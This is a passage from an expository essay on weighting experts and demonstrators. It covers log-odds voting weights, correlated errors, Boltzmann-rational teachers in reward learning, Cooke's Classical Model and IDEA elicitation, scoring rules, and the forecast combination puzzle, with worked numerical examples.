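J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred annotators are worth 3.26 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.33.

Votes have the same problem. Suppose the three weak judges in the group of five learned from the same manual and always answer alike. They now always decide a simple majority vote, so its accuracy falls from 87.7% to 60%. The accuracy of the log-odds rule falls only from 92.7% to 91.8%, because the strong pair can still outvote the three. But a dozen people who shared that manual would outvote the strong pair even with log-odds weights, because the rule would count one opinion twelve times. Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to group people whose errors go together, work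 out how often each group is right, and give each group a single log-odds weight. The dozen would then have a combined weight of 0.41.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that language models used as judges make strongly correlated errors. A panel with the best model from each of seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score by 0.2 percentage points over a simple majority, to 72.2%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel could have scored about 94%. Weights based on estimated correlations helped on one benchmark but did worse than a simple majority on another.

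Negative correlation helps a group, because one person's mistake tends to coincide with another's correct answer. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong because an opponent has secretly deceived him. The other two are each right 90% of the time, independently, and nobody knows which voter was deceived. A voter picked at random is right 60% of the time, yet the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters at 60%. But if all three agree, they must be wrong, since the deceived voter is among them. The best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and reject a unanimous verdict, and no set of weights can do both.

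### When a crowd beats one of its members

A less demanding test compares the group with a member picked at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has an expected squared error no larger than that of a randomly chosen member. The random draw can favour people with better records. The definition also allows for bias and correlated errors, because the expected squared error for a fixed quantity is the squared bias plus the variance.

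The two instructors with independent errors are a wise crowd, since averaging them equally gives an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with 2.5 for picking one at random. Picking the better instructor with probability q gives an expected error of 4 − 3q, so the equal average has lower error unless q exceeds about 92%. The inverse-variance average has an error of 0.8, which is lower than the error of 1 from a perfect pick. Davis-Stober and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion that a weighted combination is almost always better than trying to choose the best member, unless that member can be identified with certainty.

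A wise crowd can still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants had increased their bias. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but they were better than those of its members.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also find that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgements differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is less skilled than the alternatives. Suppose a group has one judge with an error variance of 1. Adding an equally good judge whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8 reduces the variance of the average to 0.9. Adding a weaker judge instead, with a variance of 2 and independent errors, reduces it to 0.75, or to 0.67 with the best weights. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* shows that accuracy and diversity trade off linearly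 when members are chosen optimally. A learner that ranked demonstrators by skill alone and kept only the top few could therefore discard useful people.

### The rationality parameter as a weight

The log-odds weight has a direct counterpart in reward learning. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of correctly picking item i over item j are

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (U(i) − U(j)).

When several people compare the same pair, the gap in value is the same for all of them, so the best weights are proportional to β. In the earlier example of an apple worth 8 and a banana worth 2, the gap is 6. The log-odds of choosing the apple are 0.6 for a person with β = 0.1 and 3 for a person with β = 0.5, so one choice by the second person balances five opposite choices by the first. To set these weights, the learner needs only the ratio of the two βs. Freedman and colleagues show that the learner can estimate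 this ratio from how often each person picks the better item of the same pair, even if the size of the gap is unknown.

A learner usually needs to estimate how much better one item is than another, as well as which is better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' rule for this. The learner starts with a probability for each of a range of possible reward functions. For every choice it observes, it multiplies each function's probability by the Boltzmann probability of that choice under that function, using the β of the person who made the choice.

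In this fuller calculation, the effect of a choice also depends on how surprising it is. Each choice pushes the estimated gap with a strength equal to β times the probability the learner had assigned to the opposite choice. If the learner already believes the apple is worth six points more, a person with β = 0.5 who picks the banana pushes the estimate about seven times as hard as a person with β = 0.1 who does the same. If both pick the apple, the more reliable person has the smaller effect, because the learner expected that choice more strongly from them.

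Occasional mistakes can therefore be informative, so the person with the highest β, whose vote gets the most weight, is not always the best one to ask. A person with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 88% of the time when it is two, so the learner can tell the two cases apart after enough choices. A person with β = 10 picks the better item almost every time in both cases. In simulations with 21 teachers of known β, Barnett and colleagues found that the most informative teachers were highly reliable ones at first, when the learner was working out which options were better, and less reliable ones later, when it was working out by how much.

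### Expertise that varies by situation

In the formulas above, p is the probability of being right on the question at hand, so a person's best weight changes if their reliability varies between questions. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time on medical questions and 55% on programming questions, and another has the reverse record. With equal numbers of each kind of question, both are right 75% of the time overall. A learner with one weight per person would weight them equally and toss a coin whenever they disagreed, which gives 75% accuracy. With separate weights for each subject, it would follow the specialist in each and be right 95% of the time.

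Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model this by letting β depend on the comparison as well as the person. They trained simulated robots using four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task. Sending each comparison to the teacher with the highest β for it, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 on walking. Each average comes from only five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied widely. The algorithm was also given each teacher's true β, which would not be possible with real people.

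Better weights do not help when nobody is competent, as when Daniels-Koch and Freedman's teachers compared behaviours from different regions, where all of them were unreliable. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours, so that the learner asked fewer such questions, slightly improved the result for walking but worsened it for pole balancing. Choosing pairs that were similar and on which the learner was also uncertain worked better than random teacher selection on both tasks.

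### Unknown competence and questions without a right answer

A learner that has to estimate competence can make large errors by putting the estimates straight into the formula, and errors in the weights can do more harm than the weighting does good. A person who has answered three questions out of three correctly has an estimated p of 1 and so an infinite weight, although someone with a true p of 0.6 would also get all three right more than a fifth of the time. Berend and Kontorovich note that, when the learner has only a record of past answers, no decision rule is best for every possible set of true competences. For short records they analyse another weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which is always finite but prevents the learner from taking full advantage of an outstanding expert.

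The formulas also require a right answer, since otherwise p has no meaning. Nitzan and Paroush assume people with "identical objectives", and Shapley and Grofman exclude cases in which people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree even on the criteria for a good choice. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where there may be no correct choice, an analyst could define one as whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. Competence then means agreeing with that majority. In the example of the hundred drivers, nine in ten of whom prefer a comfortable ride, an expert who always chose speed would almost always count as wrong and receive a large negative weight, regardless of driving skill.

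## Testing experts on questions with known answers

The formulas for the best weights take each person's competence as given. One way to measure it is to ask people questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Risk analysts have done this for decades when policy-makers needed numbers that no dataset could supply, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Such tests can be part of structured expert elicitation, a documented and repeatable procedure for turning experts' knowledge into numbers. The best-known method for weighting the experts is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991.

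### Collecting the estimates

Suppose a car company asks experts for the highest safe speed on a wet bend. If the question is vague, one expert may picture a lorry and another a sports car, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to skill. So the company has to specify the vehicle, the tyres, the depth of water and what counts as safe.

Each expert then privately gives three numbers, for example 50, 60 and 75 km/h. These are the expert's 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. This expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 50, a 5% chance that it is above 75, and equal chances that it is above or below 60. The expert is therefore 90% sure that it lies between 50 and 75.

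The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") adds a discussion. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants of varied backgrounds, because age, experience and publications poorly predict who will judge well. The experts research the questions and make private estimates. A facilitator shows them everyone's answers under codenames, and they discuss the evidence and what the questions mean. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

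In Hemming and colleagues' example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16, although all the others were 0.5 or lower. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

IDEA's standard format for quantities avoids percentiles, which many experts find difficult. Experts instead give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same level of confidence. If an expert's best guess is 60 and they are 60% sure of a range from 50 to 70, the 90% range is 1.5 times as wide, from 45 to 75. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman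 and colleagues mention a version with fixed percentiles, which fits Cooke's scoring directly.

The older Delphi method also uses repeated rounds, but its experts stay anonymous and communicate only through the facilitator, and its original aim was consensus. IDEA lets experts talk to one another and does not ask them to agree. In a forecasting tournament on world events, Hanea and colleagues found that most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion moved towards what happened. The study had no control group that estimated twice without discussion, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking again.

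### Choosing the calibration questions

The analyst scores the experts on some of the questions, called calibration questions. The best calibration questions are about the same subject as the real questions and have answers that nobody knows yet. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking experts in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The next best are questions about existing but unpublished data or about future results from a related subject. Questions about past results from a related subject are a last resort.

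Sometimes analysts have to test experts on a related subject. In one study, analysts wanted to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed on that pairing, so they asked the experts about the same parasite in a different oyster species and about a related parasite in the same oyster species.

Calibration questions should require judgement about uncertain quantities rather than memory of facts, and should have the same format as the real questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. Ten calibration questions is the usual number, though Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more.

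### Statistical accuracy

Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match what happened. If the percentiles are right, 5% of true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. For ten questions the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The analyst compares them with the observed counts by calculating

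G = 2 × the sum over the four intervals of [observed × ln(observed / expected)],

where an interval with no answers adds nothing. A larger G means a worse match. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of G, the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would get a G at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals.

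Here is the calculation for two experts:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected count | Expert A's count | Added to A's G | Expert B's count | Added to B's G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 1.386 | 4 | 16.636 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | −0.942 | 1 | −3.008 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 4 | −0.942 | 2 | −3.244 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 1.386 | 3 | 10.751 |
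| Total | 10 | 10 | 0.89 | 10 | 21.13 |

Expert B claimed to be 90% sure of each range, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside. Four of them fell below B's 5th percentile, where only 0.5 would be expected, and these add 2 × 4 × ln(4 / 0.5) = 16.636 to B's test statistic. The p-values are 0.83 for A and 0.0001 for B.

Such overconfidence is common. In 49 studies that Cooke (2022) analysed in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests.

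The score is crude when there are few questions. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect 1 would require half an answer in some intervals. A perfect score requires at least 20 questions. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who has A's counts with a second expert who gave the same estimates, except that four of the second expert's medians were exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling below the median, so the second expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score was only 0.39. They advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, but the Classical Model makes weights proportional to these scores. If the two experts were about equally informative, the one with four perfect medians would get less than half as much weight as the other.

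### Informativeness

An expert who knows little can still be statistically accurate by giving honest, very wide ranges. The Classical Model therefore also scores informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is.

For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. A background distribution spreads probability evenly over this range, or evenly on a logarithmic scale if the estimates span several orders of magnitude. The expert's distribution puts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability in the four intervals and spreads it evenly within each. Informativeness is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to the background:

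I = the sum over the four intervals of [p × ln(p / r)],

where p is the expert's probability for an interval and r is the background probability. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose an expert's percentiles for a percentage are 40, 50 and 60. The background probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so

I = 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.4) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.1) = −0.208 + 1.354 = 1.146.

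An expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. Cooke (2022) gives this rule of thumb in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. The score also depends on the spacing of the percentiles within the range. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though the range is 60 points wide, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

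The analyst averages these scores over all the questions. The true answer affects an expert's informativeness only by occasionally widening the background range, so confident experts can score equally well whether they are right or wrong.

### From scores to weights

The weight of an expert whose statistical accuracy reaches a chosen cut-off is

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness.

An expert below the cut-off gets a weight of zero. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights sum to one.

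Suppose expert A has an information score of 1 and expert B has a score of 2. Even with no cut-off, A's weight is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and B's is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, so B's share of the total weight is about 0.02%. Any of the usual cut-offs would remove B.

Accuracy also dominates the weights in real panels. Cooke reports that statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness typically varies by a factor of less than three. Informativeness therefore mainly separates experts of similar accuracy. This is deliberate, because a narrow range from an inaccurate expert is misleading.

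If an analyst applied the inverse-variance rule for numerical estimates using the experts' own statements of uncertainty, the expert who claimed the smallest errors would get the most weight, even if that expert was no more accurate than the others. In the forecasting tournament, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the narrowness of people's ranges and the accuracy of their forecasts.

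Some analysts use a fixed cut-off, such as 0.05 or 0.01. Others score the weighted combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. This usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts can also vary the weights by question, using each expert's informativeness on that question alone. An expert who feels unsure about one question can then give a wider range and receive less weight there, but this only helps if experts know which questions they are unsure about.

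A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating their real beliefs is the only way for experts to get their best expected score. Under such a rule, an expert who narrows their ranges to look more informative would expect to lose more than they gain, because more true answers would fall outside the ranges. The Classical Model has this property only asymptotically, as the number of calibration questions grows, and the proof also requires a cut-off. With ten questions, the incentive to be honest is only approximate.

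This concern for incentives is also why the model does not simply choose the weights that make the combination score best. Cooke notes that when analysts try that on real data, the weights generally fail to reflect how well each expert performed. Experts could also try to shift the result by misreporting their beliefs.

### Combining the estimates

The Classical Model combines experts with a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions:

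f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

A logarithmic pool multiplies the distributions instead, raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × …

Suppose one expert puts the probability that a tyre will hold at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.70. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

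If both experts say 0.9, both pools give 0.9, because neither counts agreement as extra evidence. Under the rule for independent votes, when two people who are each right 90% of the time agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. The pools are therefore overcautious if the experts reasoned independently, but safer if they learned from the same textbook.

Some analysts average the percentiles instead of the distributions. They take the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, and do the same for the medians and 95th percentiles. Suppose one expert is sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, another is sure that it lies between 10 and 11, and each considers every value in their range equally likely. Averaging the percentiles puts the quantity between 5 and 6, which both experts had ruled out. A linear pool gives a 50% chance to each expert's range. A logarithmic pool is undefined, because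 at every value at least one expert's probability is zero.

A similar choice arises when a robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose one driver passes a fallen branch on the left and another on the right. Averaging their steering angles would send the car into the branch. A linear pool, which copies the frequencies of the two actions, would go left half the time and right half the time.

Cooke shows that averaging experts' percentiles gives a distribution whose variance does not depend on how far apart their estimates are, so the result does not reflect their disagreement. In the example, the averaged distribution has a variance of 1/12, the same as each expert's own. The linear pool has a variance of 1/12 + 25, where the 25 comes from the gap between the experts' estimates.

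The case for averaging percentiles is that linear pools, which average probabilities, can be too spread out. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging percentiles always gives the lower variance and can produce a better forecast. Averaging percentiles is also simple, which is why most users of IDEA choose it.

However, Cooke found that averaged percentiles were often overconfident. Their statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with only two for equally weighted linear pools. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge similar evidence from other large comparisons but still recommend averaging percentiles until analysts have tested the alternatives further within IDEA.

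Averaging experts' single best guesses has another problem. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in these guesses appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The average may not stabilize as more experts are added, because one extreme guess can outweigh all the rest, as in the first round of the starfish example.

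### Other ways to score experts

The Brier score is a common way to score probability forecasts. In its original form, for a yes-or-no event, it is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. However, Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality.

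In one example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in each group. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in each group below 50% and on 99% of the days in each group above 50%. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, since it almost never rains when they say 45%. Yet their average Brier score is 0.18, much better than the first forecaster's 0.34.

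Nane and Cooke consider this a flaw in the Brier score, but which forecaster is better depends on how people use the forecasts. An insurer who sets prices from the stated probabilities should prefer the first. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% would choose correctly on 99% of days with the second forecaster and on 75% with the first. A value learner that copies people's choices is more like the person with the umbrella.

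For numerical estimates, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between an expert's cumulative distribution and a step function at the true value. The original version depends on units, so switching from metres to centimetres changes the score. Nane and Cooke remove this dependence by replacing each true value with the percentile at which it falls in the expert's distribution. They also derive the exact probabilities needed for a p-value, so their test does not rely on the chi-square approximation and might need fewer calibration questions.

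But their version cannot detect when an expert consistently guesses too high or too low. An expert for whom every true value falls at the 40th percentile gets the same score as one for whom half fall at the 40th and half at the 60th. It also gives its best score to an expert for whom every true value falls exactly at the median, even though that expert's ranges are far too wide.

In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025), Rongen, Nane and colleagues compared the chi-square score with the new CRPS and three standard tests of fit on the same 49 studies. With the usual assumption that probability is spread evenly between percentiles, 27% of experts passed (scored above 0.05) on the chi-square score, 32% on the CRPS and 62% on the most lenient test, which is less sensitive to overconfidence.

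All the measures except chi-square also require a guess about the shape of each expert's distribution between the stated percentiles. To test such guesses, Rongen and colleagues took studies in which experts had given five percentiles, removed two, and tried to reconstruct those two from the other three. Neither of the two shapes they tried worked well. The researchers advise against the CRPS because it encourages experts to give overly wide ranges, and they recommend keeping chi-square as the default.

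### Test tasks for demonstrators

To weight demonstrators in a similar way, the designers of a value learner would need test tasks from the same field as the real tasks, with good outcomes that are already known. Drivers could stop on a wet track while instruments measure the distance, or hold a line through a bend. For people who teach a robot to fold towels, a camera could check whether the edges meet. No such measurement shows how fast a passenger's ride ought to be, so the driving tests could set weights for car control but not for comfort.

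The tests should involve performing the task. A driver who estimates stopping distances accurately may still brake badly. Given the evidence that experts' skill at one kind of estimate does not carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to driving.

The Classical Model's accuracy score does not apply directly to demonstrations, because it is calculated from percentiles and a demonstrator supplies only actions. Experts who give well-calibrated ranges do not necessarily give accurate best guesses either. Nane and Cooke found only a weak rank correlation, −0.25, between experts' statistical accuracy and the percentage error of their medians.

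Designers could instead count successes and use the log-odds weights for people of known competence, but they would need many tests. A demonstrator who succeeds at 8 of 10 tests has an estimated weight of 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to weights from −0.2 to 3.7. With 80 successes out of 100, the interval for the weight narrows to between 0.9 and 1.9.

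Everyone should take the same tests, because differences in difficulty can far outweigh differences in skill. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers to 16 questions fell within the distributions given by 20 experts in an ice-sheet study. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation, and differences between experts for less than 2%. Similarly, a demonstrator given small, stiff towels could look more skilled than one given large, floppy ones.

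People who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. Experts find it hard to tell calibration questions about future events from the real questions, and designers could make test tasks similarly hard to spot by mixing them into ordinary recording sessions. For a project like *COBALT*, with about 50 operators and 7,500 demonstrations, ten tests per person would add about 500 recordings, or 7%. A hundred tests per person would add about 5,000, although the robot could also learn from those recordings.

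## When performance weights beat equal weights

Test scores justify unequal weights only if the experts' differences in skill persist (premise 2) and weights calculated from a short test work better than equal ones (premise 4). Premise 2 can be true while premise 4 is false, because a real difference in skill may be too small to measure with ten or twenty questions.

### Whether differences in skill persist

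An expert may outscore the others on ten questions because of skill, luck, or the others' tiredness. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested these explanations by shuffling experts' answers. They used 49 studies conducted with the Classical Model since 2006, covering 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Cooke invented the model, so he has a stake in the result, but the data are public.

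Suppose 15 experts each answer the same 10 questions. For each question, a computer randomly reassigns the 15 answers among 15 imaginary experts, one answer each. The shuffled panel contains the same answers as the real one, but none of its members has consistent skill. If the real experts differed only by luck or tiredness, the real panel's scores should look like those of a shuffled panel.

The two experts from the worked example of statistical accuracy show why shuffling changes the scores. Expert A scored 0.83 and expert B 0.0001, an average of 0.42. Shuffling their answers could produce two imaginary experts. The true answers might fall into the first one's four intervals 3, 2, 3 and 2 times, and into the second one's 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. These imaginary experts would score 0.014 and 0.10, an average of 0.06. Mixing a good record with a bad one gives two poor records, so where skill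 is consistent, the real panel should have the higher average.

Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its experts 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which would happen by chance about once in 15 trillion attempts. The panels' lowest scores were harder to explain by luck than their highest, so the evidence for consistently bad experts is stronger than the evidence for consistently good ones. The researchers roughly estimated that luck could still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

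This is strong evidence that skill persists from one question to the next within a session, but it does not show that the same experts would do better a year later or on another task. Part of what persists may be a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, rather than ignorance of the subject.

The evidence that past performance predicts later performance is weaker over longer periods. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), studied 1.3 million fantasy football managers, who pick teams of real footballers and score points when those footballers play well. The number of seasons played and the average past ranking together explained 23% of the variation in the next season's scores. In the forecasting tournament on world events, Hanea and colleagues put the previous year's best forecasters into a group of their own without telling them. That group did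 better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Picking the single best person is especially risky because the winner of a close contest was usually lucky as well as skilled. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a newspaper survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports that the winners of forecasting contests, who could be identified only afterward, had an average error of 15%, compared with 20% for the average of all forecasts and about 22% for a forecaster picked at random.

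Equal weights could beat performance weights even among experts who truly differ, if the analyst measured the differences too roughly. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that performance weights must be better whenever luck cannot explain the differences between experts. Only a direct comparison of the two weightings can show whether performance weights are better.

### Performance weights in 49 expert panels

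Researchers seldom learn the answers to the real questions, so they split the calibration questions into a training set, which they use to calculate the weights, and a test set, which they use to score the result. Cooke and colleagues put 80% of the questions in the training set. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training, and they averaged the results over all 45.

Performance weighting had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness) than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in five million attempts. Its score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting.

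The gain came entirely from informativeness, because performance weights produced narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was modestly lower with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, although an expert with perfect percentiles would average only 0.5 on this measure. Narrower ranges are useful to a planner who has to act on them, but a user who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to switch from equal weights.

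Most of the benefit came from panels with an outstanding member. The combined score rose by a factor of 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight, and by a factor of 1.4 in the others. It rose by a factor of 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and by a factor of 1.2 in the rest. The number of experts and the number of questions mattered less.

The weights can be very unstable. An ice-sheet study had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for training. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these training sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which three questions the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

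Scoring the weights on the questions used to calculate them makes them look much better than they are. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of the studies. On the original questions, the combined score for performance weights was typically 3.36 times that for equal weights. On held-out questions, with the weights calculated from the other 80%, the ratio was typically 1.44. It ranged across individual studies from 0.44, where equal weights did better, to 7.5.

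Performance weights also seem to make single-number predictions slightly more accurate. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted pool of their distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions. Performance weighting reduced the typical error by only about 12%, on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that on held-out questions from 62 mostly older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time.

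### The dispute over how to test the weights

Robert Clemen first questioned in 2008 whether performance weights would work on new questions. As Colson and Cooke describe his analysis, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but they would do at least that well by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the method and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40.

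Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and the other gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed results, the two get equal weight, and together they give heads a 50% chance. Now remove one tail. The first expert looks four times as good as the second, so the combined probability of tails is

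0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The analyst then scores this prediction on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Over all ten tosses, the predictions assign the actual results only about 1% of the probability that the original combination assigned them.

The coin example overstates the bias because it assumes exactly five heads in ten tosses, so removing any result leaves the opposite result in the majority among the other nine. Averaged over all the ways ten tosses could fall, the procedure fairly estimates how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth, provided the score is a simple sum over tosses. But the Classical Model's accuracy score is not such a sum, and removing one question can change an expert's score by a factor of three or more, so the procedure suits that model poorly.

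Other ways of dividing the questions have favoured performance weights. Cooke took the 13 older panels with at least 16 questions, split each panel's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division in 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45. Colson and Cooke found minor errors in Eggstaff's program and corrected them before using it themselves. They also note large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software, so some of the disagreement may come from programming.

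Researchers also disagree about how to judge whether performance weights beat equal weights. The Classical Model is designed to improve the combined score, so using that score favours the model. Clemen suggested measuring how close the median came to the truth. Colson and Cooke reply that the model is meant to produce good statements of uncertainty, which is a different goal from producing good medians. Both measures are reasonable, but someone who only needs a best guess should give more weight to Clemen's.

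In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the Classical Model to estimates they had collected with the IDEA protocol. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with two versions of performance weighting that chose the cut-off to maximize the score. Statistical accuracy was about the same, and the gain again came from narrower ranges. With these versions, some groups' best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's. The researchers tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them, which favors performance weighting, but they still concluded that it does not guarantee improvement.

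Hanea and colleagues found a slight improvement when they applied performance weights within their group of top forecasters, but it was not statistically significant. A small gain is unsurprising because they had already removed most of the weaker forecasters.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have struggled with the same problem for decades when combining forecasts. An analyst can estimate the best weights from past errors, but in practice a simple average often does better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

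Smith and Wallis offered an explanation in 2009: estimating the weights introduces errors of its own, and these can cost more than the weighting gains. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), worked out the theory. Suppose an analyst combines two unbiased forecasts, y₁ and y₂, using an estimated weight w that is independent of them. The variance of the combined forecast is then

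V(average w) + Var(w) × Var(y₁ − y₂),

where V is the variance formula for fixed weights. The second term is zero for equal weights, because they never change. It is largest when the weights are uncertain and the forecasts often disagree. If the estimated weight also correlates with the forecasts, the combination can be biased even though neither forecast is.

The two driving instructors who estimate safe speeds show how much this matters. Their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. Suppose the analyst does not know these variances and estimates them from the instructors' squared errors on a few test questions, then uses inverse-variance weights. The table compares them with a closer pair whose variances are 1 and 1.5, assuming that all the errors follow a bell curve:

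| Variance of the combined estimate | Instructors with variances 1 and 4 | Instructors with variances 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Equal weights | 1.250 | 0.625 |
| Weights from 2 test questions | 1.158 | 0.807 |
| Weights from 10 test questions | 0.861 | 0.654 |
| Weights from 100 test questions | 0.805 | 0.606 |

For the closer pair, weights from ten questions do worse than equal weights. The analyst needs at least 23 questions to beat equal weights on average, and even a hundred reduce the variance by only 3%. For the pair who differ widely, two questions are enough to improve on equal weights on average, and ten capture most of the possible gain.

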